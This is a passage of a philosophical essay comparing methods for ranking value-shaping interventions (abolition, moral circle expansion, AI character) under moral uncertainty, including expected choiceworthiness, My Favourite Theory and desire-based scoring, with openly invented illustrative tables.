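# Ranking value-shaping interventions under moral uncertainty: expected choiceworthiness, moral parliaments and bargaining

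## What is being ranked and where moral uncertainty enters

A value change is a lasting change in what people or institutions care about and act on, and a value-shaping intervention is a project whose main aim is to bring one about. Examples include the campaign against the slave trade, present-day efforts to win moral concern for farmed animals, and some work on how AI systems should behave. These projects interest people who want to improve the long-run future because a lasting change in values keeps influencing decisions long after the project ends.

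Ranking such projects is harder than ranking vaccines because whether a value change is an improvement depends on which moral theory is right, and nobody knows that for certain. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and over the past few decades they have proposed several formal methods for choosing under it: averaging the scores that different theories give an option, holding a vote in an imagined parliament of theories, or working out what bargain the theories' representatives would strike. These methods can rank the same projects differently. To see why, it helps to separate the part of a project's value that depends on facts from the part that depends on ethics.

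### Value-shaping and survival

The usual historical example is British abolitionism. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) recounts how a small group of London activists began to campaign against the slave trade in the late 1780s, when most Britons who thought about the trade at all saw it as a fixed part of the world. Within a few years, petitions came from all over the country and people boycotted slave-grown sugar. The conservative reaction to the French Revolution delayed the movement, but Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, and the British Navy spent decades suppressing other nations' slave trade. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that plenty of people already thought slavery was wrong before the campaign but did nothing about it. The activists mostly changed people's willingness to act,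 which bears on how to define a value change.

One proposed value-shaping intervention is moral circle expansion, which Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, define as a community giving more moral consideration to entities that used to get less than full consideration. The definition is deliberately neutral, so one can agree that a circle has expanded and still think the expansion a mistake. Anthis and Paez argue for extending concern to all sentient beings, those capable of good and bad experiences, because the number of such beings in the far future could be astronomical. They also report the doubts of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who holds that changing long-term values should not be a priority, partly because people's values will shift anyway as they reflect, and partly because the contest between rival values may be zero-sum.

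A more recent proposal concerns the character of AI systems, meaning how honest, obedient or altruistic they are, and in what circumstances. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect AI systems to advise political leaders, draft legislation and run organisations, so that the systems' dispositions in effect become those of institutions. MacAskill and Davidson also expect talking to these systems to shift users' ethical views.

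Shaping values differs from making survival more likely, since a project that lowers the risk of human extinction can leave everybody's values as they are. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving civilisation can expect a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk adds 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising the surviving futures to 100% adds 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. That ratio compares the size of the two problems, not how easy they are to solve, and MacAskill regards doubts about how easily flourishing can be improved as the best argument against working on it. Value-shaping is also only one way to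 work on flourishing.

The case for survival work depends on a contested moral judgement about which populated futures are better, as well as the judgement that some future is better than none. Forethought's research essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation in the time the Earth has left. If none did, there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. On those guesses, human extinction leads to an empty future only about a quarter of the time, so the value of preventing it depends heavily on whether a human civilisation would be better than its replacement. The case for a value-shaping intervention depends entirely on comparing populated futures.

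### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way of taking such a case apart. Take some feature of the world, for instance widespread concern for animals, and some event that affects it, for instance a campaign. Let V be the total value the feature contributes and T the time for which it lasts, both on the assumption that the event happens. Let ∆V and ∆T be the differences the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

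- Significance: Sig = ∆V / ∆T, the average value per unit of time over the time the event adds.
- Persistence: Per = T, the feature's whole duration given the event.
- Contingency: Con = ∆T / T, the share of that duration that is due to the event.

Multiply the three and the durations cancel, leaving

∆V = Sig × Per × Con.

The equation is true by construction. It is useful because it splits one very hard estimate into three that are somewhat less hard.

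In their worked example, a feature's potential value doubles each period (1, 2, 4, 8). The feature is present in periods 2 and 3 without the event, and in all four periods with it. Persistence is therefore 4 and contingency is 1/2. Significance is the average value over the two added periods, (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. The product of the three is 9, which matches the sum of the values in periods 1 and 4. Significance differs from the average value per period both without the event (3) and with it (3.75).

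The definitions fit best when an event makes a feature last longer without changing its value in the meantime. If a project improves a feature without prolonging it, ∆T = 0 and significance is undefined. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues sketch an alternative in which significance is V/T and contingency is ∆V/V, but they do not insist on either version. Under uncertainty, they replace V and T with their expected values throughout, and they warn against averaging the factors separately and then multiplying them. For example, if an event is equally likely to add one period worth 1 or nine periods worth 9 each, the average significance and the average added time are both 5. Multiplying these averages gives 25, but the expected gain is 41.

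Persistence and contingency are mainly matters of fact. Historians' dispute over abolition, for example, is essentially about contingency. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up its slave system because the West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. If that were the full explanation, slavery would have ended without the activists, and their contingency would be close to 0. But research in the 1970s showed that the slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century, and according to Wyman-McCarthy, almost all scholarship now at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it independently of British example or force. He is wary of going much further, and says that if the campaigner Thomas Clarkson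 had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. Nobody can give a precise figure for contingency here, but people with opposite moral theories could read the same archives and settle on the same rough range.

The same goes for AI character. MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the main objection to working on it, which is that competition between companies and users' instructions will determine how the systems behave, whatever anyone decides today. They reply that these pressures leave a good deal of room for choice, and that early systems shape what the public expects of later ones, so more than one stable outcome is possible. Both sides are making predictions about markets and public opinion.

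A general form of this objection is that all such effects "wash out" over long enough periods. Forethought answers that values changed so much in the past because people die, cannot fix their successors' values and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes, and that advanced AI could remove each of these limits. This is also a speculative forecast. Assessing persistence takes some judgement, since somebody has to decide how much concern for animals can change over five centuries before it stops being the same feature. Still, how long an effect persists is not a question that a moral theory can settle.

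Unlike persistence and contingency, significance, meaning how good or bad each added period is, depends directly on the moral theory, and its sign can differ between theories. Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* supports wider moral concern but quotes a warning from the writer Brian Tomasik that most people who care about wild animals in a general way conclude that their habitats, where animals suffer a great deal, should be preserved. Someone who values flourishing wildlife will count the preserved habitat as a gain, while someone who agrees on every fact but cares above all about reducing suffering may count it as a loss. When a project prolongs a feature, persistence and contingency are both positive, so significance alone determines the sign of the product. High persistence therefore doesn't by itself count in a project's favor, because it enlarges a harm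 as readily as a benefit.

Ethics also affects persistence indirectly, because on some moral views a benefit counts for less merely because it comes later. This is called pure time preference. Suppose a feature is worth 4 in every period and would last 90 periods without a project and 100 with it. On a theory with no time preference, the project is worth 10 × 4 = 40, whether the ten added periods come at the beginning or at the end. With a discount of 2% per period, counting from the present, ten periods added at the end (numbers 91 to 100) are worth about 6 in total, while ten added at the start, because the project brought the change forward, are worth about 36. Persistence is 100 and contingency 0.1 in every version, and the discount shows up as lower significance. A theory with pure time preference therefore gives much more reason to hasten a value change than to prolong one.

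### Theories, credences and an invented example

Methods for handling moral uncertainty need three more terms, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) provides the standard framework for them. A moral theory is a complete view of what makes outcomes or acts better or worse. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person assigns to a theory being true. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing an option. Some theories only rank options by choiceworthiness. Others also support comparisons of size, such as "the step from A to B matters three times as much as the step from B to C". Choiceworthiness under these theories can be written as a score, though its zero point and unit are conventional.

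A theory that judges acts by their outcomes can take its scores directly from ∆V. Common-sense morality usually includes considerations besides outcomes, such as a rule against manipulating people. A fuller treatment would include these in the score, but the example below leaves them out.

The comparison covers four interventions, plus doing nothing, under three moral theories. The total-welfare view ranks futures by the sum of welfare in them, whoever has it. The suffering-focused view prioritises preventing suffering over creating happiness. The human-centred common-sense view gives most weight to people and to recognisable human lives going well. All the numbers, including the credences, are invented to show how the methods behave and are not estimates.

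| Intervention | Total-welfare view (credence 0.3) | Suffering-focused view (credence 0.2) | Human-centred common-sense view (credence 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading maximising values | 100 | −40 | −6 |
| Spreading anti-suffering norms | −20 | 50 | 2 |
| Widening moral concern to animals and digital minds | 40 | 10 | −2 |
| Protecting open moral reflection | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

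"Maximising values" means a drive to fill the future with as much welfare as possible. This is close to ideal on the total-welfare view, but on the suffering-focused view a future that large contains too much misery. Roughly the reverse is true of anti-suffering norms, which do well on the suffering-focused view but worse on the total-welfare view, because a society that follows them may forgo a great deal of happiness. Protecting open moral reflection means getting institutions to keep moral questions open and keep taking argument seriously. It resembles what MacAskill calls "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be.

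The row for wider moral concern shows how the formula produces such scores. Suppose the concern lasts 100 periods if the project goes ahead, and would have lasted 90 without it. Then Per = 100 and Con = 0.1 on every theory. Let significance be 4 on the total-welfare view, 1 on the suffering-focused view and −0.2 on the common-sense view, where the benefits to animals hardly register and people bear some cost. The scores are:

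- total-welfare view: 4 × 100 × 0.1 = 40
- suffering-focused view: 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10
- common-sense view: −0.2 × 100 × 0.1 = −2

A mistake about the facts behind persistence or contingency multiplies every score in the row by the same factor. With Con = 0.2, the scores would be 80, 20 and −4. A mistake about significance can change only one score. If Tomasik's worry about habitats is well founded, the suffering-focused figure for significance might be −1 instead of 1, which would make that score −10.

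The table also relies on the assumption that each column is internally coherent. Determining whether a point in one column is worth the same as a point in another is a separate, hard problem.

### Why not follow the most probable theory?

My Favourite Theory avoids that problem by using a single column. Under this rule, an option is appropriate if and only if it is permissible on the theory in which the chooser has the highest credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, grant that the rule is very easy to apply and requires no comparison between theories. In the example, the favourite theory is the common-sense view, with a credence of 0.5, and its best option is protecting open moral reflection.

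That may well be a sensible choice, but the rule's basis for it is poor. The rule would recommend the same thing if the total-welfare score for protecting reflection were −1,000 instead of 30, because it ignores that score. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two acts under two theories, one with credence 51% and the other with 49%. The first act is permissible on the more likely theory and gravely wrong on the other. The second is only slightly wrong on the more likely theory and permissible on the other. My Favourite Theory picks the first act, which looks reckless when the credences differ by only two percentage points.

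The rule's recommendation also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord describe someone who gives 10% credence to ethical egoism and divides the other 90% equally among ten varieties of utilitarianism. Each variety gets only 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite, and the rule recommends an act that the person may be 90% sure is wrong. The same problem arises with the invented table. Suppose the common-sense view has two versions, which differ over some question about promises but agree on every score in the table, and each gets 0.25. The total-welfare view is now the favourite at 0.3, so the rule recommends spreading maximising values, the worst option on both common-sense versions, even though the chooser has not changed their mind about any of the four interventions.

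Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory, proposed counting two theories as versions of the same one if the chooser is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This makes the count less arbitrary, but it splits theories so finely that a real person's favourite may have a tiny credence. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. The 98 versions differ only in rare cases, and on all of them the option that utilitarianism favours here is wrong. My Favourite Theory still requires Tracy to take it. Gustafsson has since turned against the rule. He argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it sometimes prescribes a series of choices that is worse in expected moral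 value than the opposite series, on every theory the chooser has any credence in.

An obvious repair is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, adding up the credences of all the theories that permit it. This rule, My Favourite Option, does not depend on how finely the theories are divided, so protecting reflection gets 0.5 whether the common-sense view is one theory or two. But it ignores the stakes, as does the rule it replaces. It also cannot choose a compromise that is not the best option on any theory, and sometimes that is the option to take. In another case from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one answer and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. Choosing the third seems clearly right, though Susan is certain that it is not the best thing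 she could do.

Widening moral concern is no theory's first choice in the table, so neither rule could recommend it, however credence is divided among the three theories. A method that could recommend it has to take into account how much is at stake on each theory as well as how probable the theory is. The most direct way to do that is to average the scores, weighted by probability.

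## Scoring a value change under each theory and averaging the scores

Philosophers call that average the expected choiceworthiness of an option, and they call the rule of choosing the option with the highest average MEC, short for "maximise expected choiceworthiness". MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend MEC for every case in which it makes sense to compare the size of one theory's scores with the size of another's. The formula is

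EC(a) = Σ pᵢ × CWᵢ(a).

Here a is an option, pᵢ is the chooser's credence in theory i, CWᵢ(a) is the option's choiceworthiness under that theory, and the sum includes every theory with nonzero credence.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing by giving the money away. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view, on which a gift to the charity Malaria Consortium scores 1,000 and a gift to close relatives scores 10. The winner's remaining credence of 0.6 is in a view that puts family first, on which the charity scores 40 and the relatives score 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the relatives' is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. MEC therefore recommends the charity, although the winner thinks the relatives are probably the better choice.

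### From two futures to one number

Before any moral theory can score a value change, someone has to describe the future with the project and the future without it. Each description covers what people would care about, how they would act on it, and for how long. It has to include a range of possibilities and their probabilities, since the project may fail or have effects nobody intended.

The next step is to suppose that each theory in turn is true and judge the difference between the two futures by its standards. Averaging over the factual possibilities gives that theory's score for the project. Doing nothing scores 0 by convention. This choice doesn't affect the ranking, because adding 50 to every figure in a column raises every project's average by the same amount. But multiplying every figure in one column by the same number can change the ranking. The calculation below takes the invented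 scores at face value and treats a point on one theory as equal to a point on another, a comparison that may turn out to be meaningless.

With credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, each theory contributes the following to the average:

| Intervention | Total-welfare view | Suffering-focused view | Common-sense view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading maximising values | 30 | −8 | −3 | 19 |
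| Protecting open moral reflection | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Widening moral concern | 12 | 2 | −1 | 13 |
| Spreading anti-suffering norms | −6 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So spreading maximising values ranks first under MEC, even though the chooser thinks it is 70% likely to be worse than doing nothing. Widening moral concern comes close to the top, although it is not ranked first under any theory, and it would win if the first two projects were unavailable.

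A small change in credence reverses this lead. If the credence in the total-welfare view is 0.25 instead of 0.30, and the other two views share the difference in proportion, open reflection leads by 13.9 to 13.2. Few people could say whether their own credence was 0.25 or 0.30. MacAskill and Ord do not assume that people have precise credences, and think that a modified version of MEC could work without them, but here a range of 0.25 to 0.35 would not settle which option ranks first. The result also depends on a single large score, which illustrates how high-stakes theories can outweigh the rest.

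### When the option is itself a set of values

Unlike a vaccine, a value-shaping project often promotes a particular moral theory. In the example, under both the total-welfare and suffering-focused views, the project that spreads the view's own values scores highest. This is reasonable up to a point, because if the total-welfare view is true, people who act on something close to it will tend to produce more of what matters. But the score then partly measures how closely the project's values resemble the theory's, and an assessor in a hurry can score that resemblance without tracing any consequences.

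Suppose, as an extreme case, that every project spreads the values of exactly one theory, and that under each theory its own project scores 100 and all the others score 0. A project's expected choiceworthiness is then 100 times the credence in its theory. MEC therefore ranks the projects by credence alone, regardless of whether they would work, and picks the most likely theory's project, as My Favourite Theory would.

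Spreading a theory's values can serve that theory badly, partly because those who adopt them may misapply them. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room holds an unconscious patient and another holds a stock of scarce insulin, and the robot has time to save only one of them. Reasoning as a utilitarian with little time and computing power, the robot predicts that the blockade will last, concludes that the insulin will save more lives, and leaves the patient to die. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end fairly soon. By utilitarian standards, a robot with a simple rule to rescue people in immediate danger would have done better.

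People who follow a demanding theory also have limited time and forecast poorly. This is one reason for rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would produce the most well-being if people generally followed them. A careful assessor who assumes the total-welfare view is true might therefore score spreading some modest rules higher than spreading the view itself.

Backlash can also make a theory's own project score worse than expected. Suppose the row for maximising values is based on a 70% chance of success, with scores of 160, −70 and −9 on the three theories, and a 30% chance of a backlash that discredits the idea, with scores of −40, 30 and 1. These average to the 100, −40 and −6 in the original table. If the chance of backlash is really 50%, the row becomes 60, −20 and −4, and the expected choiceworthiness falls from 19 to 12. Correcting this mistake about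 public opinion moves the project from first place to third, behind wider moral concern.

### Whose credences, and from when

The credences are also a problem because they are part of the chooser's moral outlook, which these projects set out to change. Suppose the campaign for anti-suffering norms goes so well that everybody, including the chooser, ends up with credences of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.25. By those credences, the campaign has an expected choiceworthiness of 27.5, and spreading maximising values has one of −10.5. If the campaign for maximising values had succeeded instead and left credences of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, its expected choiceworthiness would be 64.8. Each campaign would score well by the credences it produced. Credences that a project would itself bring about are therefore no use for judging it, since effective brainwashing would also score well by them.

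Present credences avoid the circle, but they may be poor. A sugar planter in 1780 with a 10% credence that slavery was wrong would have scored the abolition campaign using that 10%. One could instead use what philosophers call epistemic credences, the ones a person ought to have given the available evidence and arguments. MacAskill and colleagues leave the choice open and say that their theory works with either.

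MacAskill and colleagues give reasons to doubt people's credences. In psychological experiments, people who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time, and people who claimed complete certainty were wrong more than 10% of the time. Nobody can check moral beliefs this way, because there are no established answers to compare them with, but MacAskill and colleagues expect the overconfidence to be at least as bad there. They suggest using changes of mind as an indirect test. Somebody who claims 99% confidence in utilitarianism and supports egalitarianism a year later was probably overconfident. Confidence in a theory tied to a cause probably deserves particular suspicion.

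MacAskill and colleagues also imagine that Susan, the doctor who is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters, could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, setting out the views she will hold after long reflection and her reasons for them. It seems clear that she should buy it. The letter, like a campaign, would change her credences, but by giving her reasons that she can examine. This suggests that a shift in credence counts as better information only to the extent that good reasons produce it. Real moral movements mix argument with social pressure, so this rule is hard to apply. And since nobody can buy such a letter, anyone who wants to use better-informed credences has to guess from their present outlook what it would contain. Somebody who already expects it to favour the suffering-focused view should raise their credence in that view now.

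Szabo and Modgil propose a different correction, in which the credence in a theory varies from one option to another. They multiply each credence by a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how reliable the theory's assessment of that option is in the circumstances, then rescale the credences to add up to 1. In one version of the hospital case, the robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its own consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level utilitarianism, under which the robot follows a rule where there is one and calculates consequences where there isn't. The insulin room scores 1 on act utilitarianism and 4 on the two-level view, and the patient's room scores 0 and 3, so both theories favour the insulin.

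For the insulin room, both assessments rest on shaky calculations and get a factor of 0.1, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the patient's room, act utilitarianism still gets 0.1, but the two-level view has a simple rule about saving lives and gets the full factor of 1. The credences become about 0.13 and 0.87, and the average is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore goes to the patient, even though both theories rank the insulin room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods, including MEC, violates the principle when credences can vary with the option.

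Szabo and Modgil regard the result as a form of Simpson's paradox and not necessarily a fault. In a well-known example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, although women had the higher rate in four of the six largest departments. The main reason was that women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison explains the arithmetic but is weaker as a defence of the result. Women and men applied to different departments in different proportions, whereas whether act utilitarianism is true does not depend on which room the robot enters. If a credence is the probability that a theory is true, it cannot be 0.6 for one room and 0.13 for the other. Szabo and Modgil calculate a different quantity, the share of people who favour using a theory, adjusted for how well the theory suits the case.

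With a single set of credences, MEC cannot violate the principle. If CWᵢ(a) is greater than CWᵢ(b) for every theory, multiplying both sides by the same positive credences and adding the results preserves the inequality.

An assessor who distrusts long-range forecasts can make the same mistake when ranking value changes. Suppose a smaller version of the open-reflection project scores 25, 10 and 5, which is worse than the full version on every theory. If the assessor cuts the weight of the total-welfare view to a tenth for the full version alone, because its distant benefits are speculative, the full version's average falls to about 9.5 and the smaller version ranks higher with 12. Doubt about the forecast should instead lower the full version's total-welfare score from 30. If that score drops below 25, the theories no longer agree that the full version is better.

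### The case for averaging

MacAskill and Ord's main argument is that moral uncertainty doesn't need its own decision rule. People are uncertain about biology, the future and logic, and nobody thinks each subject calls for its own theory of rational choice. The standard approach to ordinary uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. MEC takes the same kind of average over moral theories instead of outcomes.

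It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories even if each one is necessarily true or necessarily false. The thousandth digit of π is also necessarily what it is, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is a 7. MacAskill and Ord add the case of Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty needed different rules, she might have to work hard to classify her doubt before she could decide what to eat. Doubts about the moral status of digital minds are often mixed up in the same way.

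This argument supports equal treatment and not risk-neutral averaging as such. MacAskill and Ord say that if the philosopher Lara Buchak is right that people may give extra weight to bad outcomes, the same should hold for moral uncertainty. In the running example that would matter a great deal. A rank-weighted rule starts from an option's worst score and adds each step up to the next score, multiplied by some function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is the probability itself, the result is MEC. If it is the probability squared, spreading maximising values gets

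−40 + 0.8² × 34 + 0.3² × 106 ≈ −8.7,

and open reflection gets 6 + 0.5² × 9 + 0.3² × 15 = 9.6. Even an exponent of 1.15, a slight aversion to risk, is enough to put open reflection first. Somebody could accept everything MacAskill and Ord say about the analogy and still reject the ranking that MEC gives.

Averaging also takes account of stakes, and this protects the chooser from a trap that catches My Favourite Option. MacAskill and Ord describe Ursula, who divides her credence almost equally among three theories. Four options get these scores:

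| Theory | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (credence 0.33) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Theory 2 (credence 0.33) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Theory 3 (credence 0.34) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Ursula starts with A. Two of the three theories rank B above A, so under My Favourite Option she switches to B. Two rank C above B, and two rank A′ above C, so she switches twice more and ends up with A′, which is worse than A on all three theories. Under MEC, the averages are 3.00 for A, 2.68 for B, 2.32 for C and 2.00 for A′, so she stays with A.

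Another argument for maximising expected value considers repeated choices. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines a disease that has infected 1,000 people and two possible responses. One has a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of saving no one, and the other is certain to save 400. Many people would take the safe response in a single case. But over 100 independent cases, always taking the risky response has only a 2.8% chance of saving fewer people than always taking the safe one. Zhao argues that all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer a policy of maximising expected value over a long series of choices, even if the choices differ, and that they should follow that policy in each choice.

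Zhao explicitly excludes moral uncertainty, and the argument doesn't carry over easily. It works because good and bad luck even out across independent cases, but whether a moral theory is true doesn't vary from case to case. If a foundation funds 100 campaigns for maximising values and the total-welfare view is false, all 100 are mistakes, and the foundation has no better chance of a good overall result than it had with one. Someone who faces many unrelated moral questions might benefit somewhat from this evening out, since errors about promises and errors about animals could offset each other. But lasting value changes are few, and their worth tends to depend on the same few questions, so repetition adds little to the case for MEC here.

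### Objectors who think moral uncertainty is irrelevant

The argument so far assumes that people's uncertainty about ethics affects what they ought to do. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, thinks it usually doesn't. On her view, which she calls actualism, what people ought to do depends on their beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral theory is true. Their credences in other moral theories matter only as evidence about the non-moral facts.

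Harman's argument starts from the premise that people deserve blame for an act only if, given their own state of mind, they ought not to have done it. If that state of mind includes their moral beliefs, then someone who acts on a monstrous moval view is blameless if they are certain of it. Harman thinks this is false, so she concludes that what people ought to do in this sense doesn't depend on their moral beliefs.

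She illustrates the difference with Bob, who has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter. After hearing some conservative speeches, Bob has a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is deeply wrong. If the supposed wrong is serious enough, MEC implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach her, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused. In another of her cases, a slaveholder in the early 1800s has heard abolitionist speeches and is 10% sure that beating slaves is deeply wrong. Harman agrees that he should stop, but her reason is that he knows he is beating captive people and this is in fact wrong. She thinks this reason applies whatever credence he gives to abolitionism.

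MacAskill and colleagues reject the link with blame. They say that certainty alone excuses nobody. But they think a person like Susan, who has considered all the evidence and arguments and still cannot tell which act is right, deserves no blame for choosing the one that avoids a grave wrong. Harman answers that believing a wrong act to be required already involves caring too little about what makes it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues do not accept that this applies to someone who has done everything one could expect of them to find out which act is right.

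Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies instead that what matters is how probable the moral claims are, not how probable the agent finds them. A conscientious person thinks "if there is a slight chance that this is wrong, avoid it", not "if I have a slight credence that this is wrong, avoid it". Sepielli judges the probability that women have a "proper role" that excludes driving to be about zero, so Bob's 10% credence does not excuse him. Sepielli accepts that in calling the probability zero he is expressing his own credence, and that somebody else may disagree. On this view, the probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 used to rank value changes are claims about how well supported the theories are, and a chooser who uses them has to be ready to defend them.

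Sepielli also explains why such a norm is worth having. Someone who wants to do what there is most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can still make their best attempt. Under actualism, a funder should support whichever project is best on the true theory, which doesn't help a funder who doesn't know which theory is true.

Brian Weatherson objects that nobody thinks this way about their own interests. In his example, a man can stop at an art gallery on his way home. He won't enjoy the art, but he gives a small credence to the view that appreciating beauty is good for him. Weatherson thinks he makes no mistake by walking past. MacAskill and Ord reply that the visit would take up time he could spend on something more enjoyable. If he had two equally long routes home and one passed great architecture, they think he should take that one. They also give the example of Rebecca, who is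 evenly divided between the view that a good life is a pleasant one and the view that it is one of self-realisation. She can choose a life with nearly all the pleasure and nearly all the self-realisation available to her, or one that maximises either at the expense of the other. They think she should surely choose the first, though it is not the best life on either view.

Weatherson also argues that good people are motivated by things like honesty or other people's suffering, and that there is something fetishistic about caring whether one's acts are right as such. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a person can care about both, and that someone moved only by particular values still has to decide what to do when unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty. The same seems true of choosing between value changes, since a person can worry that spreading maximising values will lead to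 cruelty without thinking about rightness in the abstract.

A third critic, Brian Hedden, holds that moral facts, unlike many ordinary facts, are in principle accessible to anyone who thinks hard enough, and that ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, replies that even a serious moral agent may be unable in practice to reach facts that are accessible in principle. It can be reasonable to bet on a digit of π, for example, even though the digits are also accessible in principle.

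Van de Poel's own objection concerns public decisions. He imagines a government considering a pandemic lockdown with credences of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a social-justice view and 0.2 in a libertarian view. The expected scores are 26 for no lockdown, 26 for a partial one and 31 for a full one. If people ask why the government closed the schools, it can only point to this calculation. It can't say that the lockdown protects the vulnerable or respects people's rights, because MEC combines the theories' verdicts without combining their reasons. This may not matter much for a private donor, but it matters more for a government or company that tries to change what millions of people value, because those people can fairly ask for a reason, and a comparison of scores is a poor one.

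Some also object that MEC is too demanding. Peter Singer argued that failing to give a large part of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Even people who reject the argument should give it some credence, and everyone agrees that giving is permissible, so it seems they should give to be safe. MacAskill and Ord answer that this leaves out the theory that Singer is wrong and people have positive reason to spend the money on themselves or their families. The credence in Singer's view needed to justify giving then depends on the stakes. If the gain from giving when he is right is at least ten times the loss when he is wrong, a credence of 10% is enough, but if the gain is less than a hundred times the loss, a credence below 1% is not enough.

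An equally quick argument for widening moral concern fails as it stands. The argument is that the gain is huge if animals and digital minds matter and nothing is lost if they don't, but in the table, widening concern loses 2 points on the common-sense view. For someone who divides their credence between only the common-sense and total-welfare views, widening concern beats doing nothing only if they give the total-welfare view more than about 5%.

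### Scoring by what one would want if the theory were true

Makins accepts the analogy with ordinary uncertainty but thinks that MEC averages the wrong numbers. Decision theory is about the best way for people to achieve their own ends, and it works with their preferences. MEC takes its numbers straight from the moral theories, as if the chooser cared about nothing except morality and always cared as much as the theory in question requires. Makins would replace CWᵢ(a) with the desirability of the option to the chooser, on the supposition that the theory is true:

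ED(a) = Σ pᵢ × d(a | Tᵢ).

The numbers all measure the strength of one person's desires, so they are already on one scale. A theory that supplies no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, can also be scored, because the chooser can suppose that lying is absolutely forbidden and ask how much they would then want to tell a friend the truth about their singing. A theory with enormous stakes dominates the result only if the chooser's desires would be that strong supposing the theory were true. This method compares desires across different suppositions, which the philosopher Richard Bradley thinks is confused. Makins defends it by pointing out that people readily make such comparisons between beliefs, for instance when they ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

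Suppose the total-welfare view motivates the chooser in the running example only two-fifths as much as its scores imply, while the other two views motivate the chooser fully. The total-welfare scores become 40, −8, 16 and 12, in the order of the original table. Open reflection now comes first with 9.6, followed by anti-suffering norms with 8.6 and wider concern with 5.8. Spreading maximising values, the winner under MEC, comes last with 1.

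The proposal has a particular weakness when applied to value changes, because what people would want if a strange theory were true depends on what they already care about. Somebody with common-sense attachments may find the total-welfare view hard to warm to even supposing it is correct, so their present outlook affects both their credences and their desires. The planter of 1780 might have granted that slavery was perhaps wrong and truthfully added that he would not much mind if it were. Makins can say that the planter is open to moral criticism without being irrational, and that may be right as an account of rationality. But a funder who asks which value change would be an improvement wants to know how much is at stake if a theory is true, however little anyone would care. MEC's conscientious chooser is the better model for that purpose, but the funder then still needs a way to compare the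 theories' own scores, which Makins's scale of desire would have supplied.

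## Putting rival theories on a common scale

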